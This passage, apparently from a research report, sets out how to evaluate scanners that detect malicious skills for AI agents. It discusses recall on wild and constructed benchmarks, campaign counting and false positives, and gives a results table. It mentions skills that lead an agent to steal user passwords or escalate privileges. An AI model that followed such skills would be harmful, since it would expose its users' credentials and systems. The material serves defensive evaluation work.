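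The result of a test with an agent therefore depends on the skill, the model, the request, the permissions and whether the attacker's server still works. Most of Hossain and colleagues' runs used GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023. A newer model might refuse more of the instructions or carry them out more competently.

*HarmfulSkillBench* can't replace such tests because Jiang and colleagues studied skills that help a user harm others. A model that refuses to use all of those skills could still follow one that steals the user's passwords.

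An evaluation should report agent results separately from scanner recall, for example as the share of runs in which the agent completed the attack, for each model and kind of request. Combining the two would mix failures to detect an attack with failures of the attack itself.

### Reporting a scanner's results

Evaluations should name the wild and constructed sets and report results for each separately. Depending on the mixture of wild and constructed skills taken from MalSkillBench, VirusTotal's overall recall could be almost any figure between 7% and 88%. It is just as important to report each kind of attack separately, because VirusTotal's recall within the wild set ranged from 99% on malware delivery to 7% on privilege escalation.

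Evaluations should also report recall with each campaign counted once, because one decision about a template can change the verdict on dozens of skills. When Yang and colleagues switched Cisco's scanner from Qwen3.6 to GPT-5.4, its recall fell from 92% to 39% on MalWild but only from 95% to 91% on MalSkillBench's constructed skills. If all 85 brand imitations in MalWild kept their malicious label, they make up 89% of its malicious skills, and a changed verdict on one template could explain most of the drop there. Recall for each campaign would show whether that happened.

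A sample's publication date matters most when testing scanners that rely on known attacks. The fairest test uses skills first published after the scanner's developers had fixed its rules and chosen its model. VirusTotal's 88% and the 61 skills that ClawHub's scanner caught may partly reflect attacks that their developers already knew about. Older samples are useful for checking that a scanner still detects known campaigns, but those results belong in a separate row.

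The benign skills should include a random sample from a marketplace, checked by reviewers who did not use any of the scanners under test. Popular skills and previously disputed ones are also worth including. A marketplace could use the random sample to estimate how many alerts its staff would need to review, and the popular skills to estimate how many users a mistaken block would affect.

For each group, the report should give recall and the false-positive rate, with the counts behind them. It can also give F1, preferably next to the F1 from blocking every skill. Failed scans should have their own row or a note. Skillscan-security failed to scan 53 malicious skills in Yang and colleagues' test, and they excluded these from its 85% recall. Counting them as missed would lower recall to 80% (calculated), which is closer to what a user would experience if a marketplace listed skills whose scans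 had failed.

The published results for skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 partly fit this form. The counts are calculated from Yang and colleagues' figures, and those for SkillSafetyBench are averages over three runs.

| Test group | Malicious skills blocked | Benign skills blocked |
|---|---|---|
| MalWild | 83 of 95 (87%) | 8 of 34 (24%) |
| MalSkillBench, wild | 140 of 148 (95%) | 1 of 19 (5%) |
| Five constructed sets | 599 of 641 (93%) | 28 of 536 (5%) |
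| SkillSafetyBench | About 45 of 154 (29%) | About 2 of 112 (2%) |
| Wild skills, counting each campaign once | Not reported | Not applicable |
| Attacks published after the scanner was fixed | Not reported | Not applicable |
| Random marketplace skills | Not applicable | Not reported |
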